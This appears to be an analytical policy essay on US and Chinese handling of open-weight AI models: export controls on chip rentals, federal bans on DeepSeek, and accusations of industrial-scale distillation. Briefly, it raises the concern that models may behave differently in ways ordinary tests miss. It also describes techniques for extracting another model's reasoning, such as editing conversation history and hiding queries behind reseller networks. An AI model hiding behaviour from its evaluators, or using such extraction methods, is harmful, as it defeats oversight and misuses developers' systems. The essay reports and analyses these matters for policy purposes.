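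Public weights let a company's critics, and others it would never have invited, study its model. A company could give researchers the same access to a closed model, but it would choose the researchers and could end the arrangement if it disliked their results.

Most of this research could have been done nearly as well with weights published in December instead of October, and many of the experiments would work on Glimmer. The benefit to science is a reason to publish open models eventually, but a much weaker reason to publish them before the safety report is ready. Meta's practice of selling a model first and opening it later could serve both research and safety if Meta used the months in between to watch how customers misuse the closed version, and published what it learned alongside the weights.

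## What the US and Chinese governments have done

The US and Chinese governments both want their country's open models to spread, and have said so in official plans. There is no public evidence that either government ordered a particular release. They have mostly influenced the conditions companies work under, such as who may use a model and how many chips are available to train the next one.

### American support for open weights

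The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, three months after Llama 4 disappointed developers. The Trump administration wrote in the plan that the United States needed leading open models "founded on American values", because such models could become global standards in business and research. But it let developers decide whether to publish their models, and offered mostly indirect help. It proposed making it easier for start-ups and academics to rent computing power, and encouraging small businesses to adopt open models. It also told CAISI to examine Chinese models.

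The public money that followed was modest. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, to build fully open models for science, with Nvidia providing about half. Nvidia has invested about $800 million in Reflection alone, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Nvidia has a commercial reason to invest, since developers who build on open models need chips to run them.

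Companies therefore did much more than the Action Plan to bring about the American releases of October 2026. In August, Zuckerberg was still asking Washington to lower barriers. In September, on the day Trump received Xi at the White House, Hedlin (2026) complained in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the question of what the government should do about advanced open models had received "surprisingly little attention".

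On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models. Their Republican chairmen found that the United States lacked an open-weight alternative at the price and performance the market demands. Meta had released Muse Spark Open five weeks before the report, though the committees had been investigating since April. The finding is harsh on Meta but defensible, because Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash is stronger than Muse Spark Open and cheaper to run.

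The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created an export control on certain model weights but exempted openly published ones. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it formally rescinded most of it, including the control on weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Because of the exemption, the change does not allow Meta to publish anything it could not publish before. But a later administration that wanted to restrict open releases would have to write a new rule instead of deleting an exemption.

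### Limits on Chinese models

Americans can still legally download and use Chinese open models. The restrictions so far apply to the government's own systems, and the strictest of them are only proposals.

| Measure | What it covers | Who must comply | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security order | DeepSeek, including other companies' products built on it | Federal civilian agencies | In force |
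| Senate defence bill, section 1651 | Models from at least ten Chinese developers, and their derivatives | Defense Department | Proposed in October |
| China FIREWALL Act | Models from "foreign entities of concern", and software that relies on them | Federal agencies | Introduced on 1 October |

The Department of Homeland Security issued its order in late July and made it public on 19 October, four days after Meta's release, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*. The timing is therefore not evidence for or against coordination with Meta. The order does not cover private computers or personal use (Udinmwen, 2026, *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*).

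Chan Ho-Him (2026) reported in *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban* that American officials justified the ban by pointing to DeepSeek's servers in China and the chance that Beijing could obtain sensitive data. That is a good reason to keep civil servants off DeepSeek's app, but a poor one to stop an agency from running DeepSeek's weights on its own machines, because no data then goes to DeepSeek. The House Homeland Security Committee gives a reason that does apply to downloaded weights: Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss.

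The chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked, and which Congress later paid $5 billion to remove. The comparison overstates how dependent users of open weights become on the developer. Z.ai cannot switch off a copy of GLM-5.3 running on a computer in the United States, whereas Huawei could stop supplying parts and updates for its equipment. The chairmen's claim that models are harder to trace than radios is more convincing, since a developer can download a model, adapt it and rename it.

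Senators tried to deal with renaming through section 1651, which would cover models substantially derived from a restricted one, whether by further training, distillation, compression or merging. Since most new derivatives on Hugging Face have a Chinese base model, an American contractor might have to check the origins of all the software it uses. Zhou's list of developers also omits StepFun and Ant Group, although both had open models that ranked above Meta's in October.

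Few American businesses sell directly to the Pentagon, but many supply companies that do. Experts quoted in The Star's *Washington's DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) expected the order to influence how software firms and cloud providers choose models. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the House committees examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The three companies were using Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and inventory.

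For a company considering a cheap Chinese model, the savings have to outweigh public criticism from two committee chairmen. The restrictions could help Meta more than a few extra points on the Intelligence Index would, because Muse Spark Open was comfortably first in October among the models left to a company that rules out Chinese ones.

### Action against distillation

The White House accused China in April 2026 of running industrial-scale distillation campaigns, which prompted the House inquiry, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns*. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late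 2024. The agencies describe reseller networks that hid who was querying the models, and teams that shared premium subscriptions.

They also call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, but the quantities suggest a more limited role. Developers train large models on tens of trillions of tokens, so even ten billion distilled tokens would be well under a thousandth of the total. A few billion tokens of a stronger model's reasoning could still be very valuable in post-training, which uses far less data. Distillation may explain a good part of how Chinese models learned to reason and use tools, but it cannot replace the main training or the chips needed for it.

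The agencies said only that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness" when describing the Chinese state's role. They did not allege that Beijing had ordered the practice.

The American response has also come mostly from companies. By mid-October the administration had not put any developer on the Entity List over distillation, Zhou reports. Suppliers need a licence to export American goods to a company on that list. Z.ai is already on it, but Americans still download its models. Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts and restricted users' ability to edit a conversation's history, a technique that helps extract a model's reasoning. It reported that these and other measures had cut the number of reasoning tokens outsiders could extract by 90% to 99%. David Sacks, an influential adviser to Trump on AI, suggested that such defences made government intervention less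 urgent.

There is some evidence that American safeguards against distillation work. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of roughly three trillion parameters, in November. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that it missed that date partly because the safeguards had become more effective (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, reprinted in The Business Times, 2026). One anonymous source cannot establish how much of the delay the safeguards caused. But the new chip rule only took effect on 19 November, so Z.ai must have fallen behind before the rule could have had much effect.

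### How the chip rule could slow Chinese models

The US has not consistently tightened or loosened its controls on chip exports. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, set terms for licensing sales of certain advanced chips to China in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Under the text in the Federal Register, sellers could ship China no more than half the volume they sold to American users. In May, BIS reminded exporters in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that they needed a licence to supply Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world.

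A Chinese company could still rent chips that someone else owned. The November rule targets this. In its announcement, BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it, so the decision came from well above the export-control office. The rule could delay a Chinese open model as follows:

1. A laboratory needs thousands of advanced chips working together to train a flagship model. Because it cannot freely import them, it rents them abroad. The New York Times reported, for example, that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips in Malaysia on Alibaba's behalf.
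2. Anyone who supplies American chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know that it will provide Chinese-headquartered companies with more than a set amount of computing power. Data centres that share work over a network count as one.
3. A data centre that already exceeds the limit has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Otherwise it may face restrictions on future exports, so an operator that wants Nvidia's next chips has a strong reason to drop its Chinese customers.
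4. The laboratory has fewer chips left, and uses them for experiments, training and paying customers. Training takes longer, or starts later, and so does the release of the weights.

The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, converts this to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of the newer B200s. A rough calculation shows how little that is for training. If each H100 performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, then 750 of them perform

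750 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400 seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10²² operations a day.

At six operations per active parameter per token, a model with Muse Spark Open's 42 billion active parameters would need about 290 days to train on 30 trillion tokens. Qwen3.8, with 95 billion active parameters, would need about 660 days. Lower-precision arithmetic could roughly halve both times, but a laboratory that wants a new flagship every six months would still need a much larger cluster. It could rent separate clusters below the limit to run experiments and serve customers, but it could not easily combine them for one training run because the chips in a run exchange data constantly.

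Moonshot is particularly exposed. Overseas Nvidia chips were decisive for Kimi K3, according to a report that Cornelißen cites. Even with them, the company ran short of capacity within days of launch (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). It planned to make Kimi K4 significantly larger and was looking for more of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in July (Charlene Chen, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*). The week the rule was announced, it abandoned a $150 million deal for such chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

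The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas computing power entirely. Kimi K4 would then arrive in mid-2027, about a year after K3. Z.ai's GLM-5.5 could slip from the end of 2026 to the first quarter of 2027 or later. These forecasts come from unnamed people, but they are somewhat more credible because companies rarely gain from telling customers that their next product will be late.

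The word "entirely" matters because BIS may grant some licences, clusters under the limit remain legal, and Moonshot may be able to import chips under the January terms. The November rule also controls the supply of new chips, so it has less effect on a data centre that already owns all it needs. The Select Committee on the CCP wants Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS restrict cloud access as it restricts exports. Morrison Foerster's lawyers call some of the bureau's claims about earlier rental arrangements contestable. A doubling is therefore best read as the outcome of strict enforcement with few exceptions.

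Operators showed early signs of taking the rule seriously. Data centres in Asia were sounding out American customers to replace Chinese demand. The hourly price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip also fell by 7% in November, though that may have had other causes.

A delay would give American developers perhaps six more months to catch up with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Whether they used the time would still depend on what they chose to publish, and Meta would have less reason to release the weights of its next model if it faced less Chinese competition.

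### Efficiency and home-made chips

Critics of export controls argue that scarcity pushes Chinese developers to do more with less. DeepSeek's cheap V2 model is an early example. The controls did not stop Moonshot either. Yu (2026) notes in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* that the company approached the leading American systems with comparatively limited computing resources. A newer example is GLM-5.4, which Z.ai released on 23 November, four days after the chip rule took effect. Z.ai built it on an existing model of 750 billion parameters and said that a new design allowed it to match models of two to three trillion.

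If Z.ai is right, GLM-5.5's design partly makes up for the company's shortage of chips. But a good design helps a company with plenty of chips at least as much as one with few. Chinese labs also publish many of their methods, so American developers can use them with more computing power. Kimi K3 is weaker evidence than it looks, because Moonshot relied on rented Nvidia chips to build it and faces accusations of distillation. It shows what a capable team can do with limited access to American technology, rather than with none.

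A Chinese laboratory that cannot rent Nvidia chips has to buy from Huawei or another domestic maker, which gives that maker the income and feedback to improve over time. Beijing seems to want this. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that Chinese regulators had told large technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips for the Chinese market. That decision makes sense only if the regulators were willing to accept some delay in AI to build up a domestic chip industry.

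The controls could therefore slow Chinese models in 2027 and still leave China less dependent on American chips by 2030. Laboratories lose rented computing capacity within months, while new chip factories take years to build. Supporters of the SCALE Act, another bill the Select Committee backs, partly accept this reasoning. The bill would tie American chip exports to China's own production capacity, so that China could import only chips for which it had a large-scale domestic alternative.

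### How far Beijing directs its developers

The Chinese government has endorsed open models more emphatically than the US government has. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, called for open-source projects with "international influence" and encouraged universities to count open-source contributions towards students' credits. Xi Jinping made the diplomatic case for open models in 2026, when he said that no single country should dominate AI. That principle suits China, which is behind in closed models and chips, because every capable open model weakens American companies' position, though it would suit China less if Chinese open models came to dominate.

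China also supports its developers financially. The House Homeland Security Committee lists state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power, which help developers sustain heavy losses while charging prices that American competitors struggle to match. The chairmen conclude that Beijing is deliberately using open weights to make other countries dependent. Their most striking evidence is a paper in which researchers at a state academy describe combining "low-cost technology exports" with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The paper shows that people close to the government see the strategic value of open models, but not that they designed the policy. The chairmen were also making a case for restrictions.

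Chinese companies appear to have moved before the state did. DeepSeek was already publishing its models in 2024, with private money and for its own reasons, and it released R1 months before the State Council's plan. The state then endorsed and helped to finance an approach that was already working. Its support now lets developers give away expensive models for longer than private investors might tolerate.

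Beijing also defends its companies abroad. After the US order on DeepSeek, China's commerce ministry accused Washington of ignoring a consensus between Trump and Xi and promised "all necessary measures" if Chinese interests suffered substantive harm, according to *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times.

Beijing's support for openness may have limits. The House chairmen write that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. Such a limit would be in tension with Xi's calls for sharing. The likely motive is security, since a model that can find security holes is as useful to a foreign intelligence service as to a Chinese one. Z.ai had already delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights because of the model's hacking abilities. Any restriction would apply only to future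 models.

Commercial pressure to withhold weights is better documented. Alibaba sold Qwen3-Max, its strongest model of 2025, only as a service. Some newer Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, much as Meta's licence does. Moonshot sold Kimi K3.1 Pro for almost two weeks before publishing the weights.

The chip rule could strengthen this pressure or relieve it. A chip shortage is already one reason to publish weights, since hosting companies can then serve the customers. But if Moonshot can finish only one flagship model a year, it will need to earn more from each, and giving one away within two weeks will cost the company more than it did in November.
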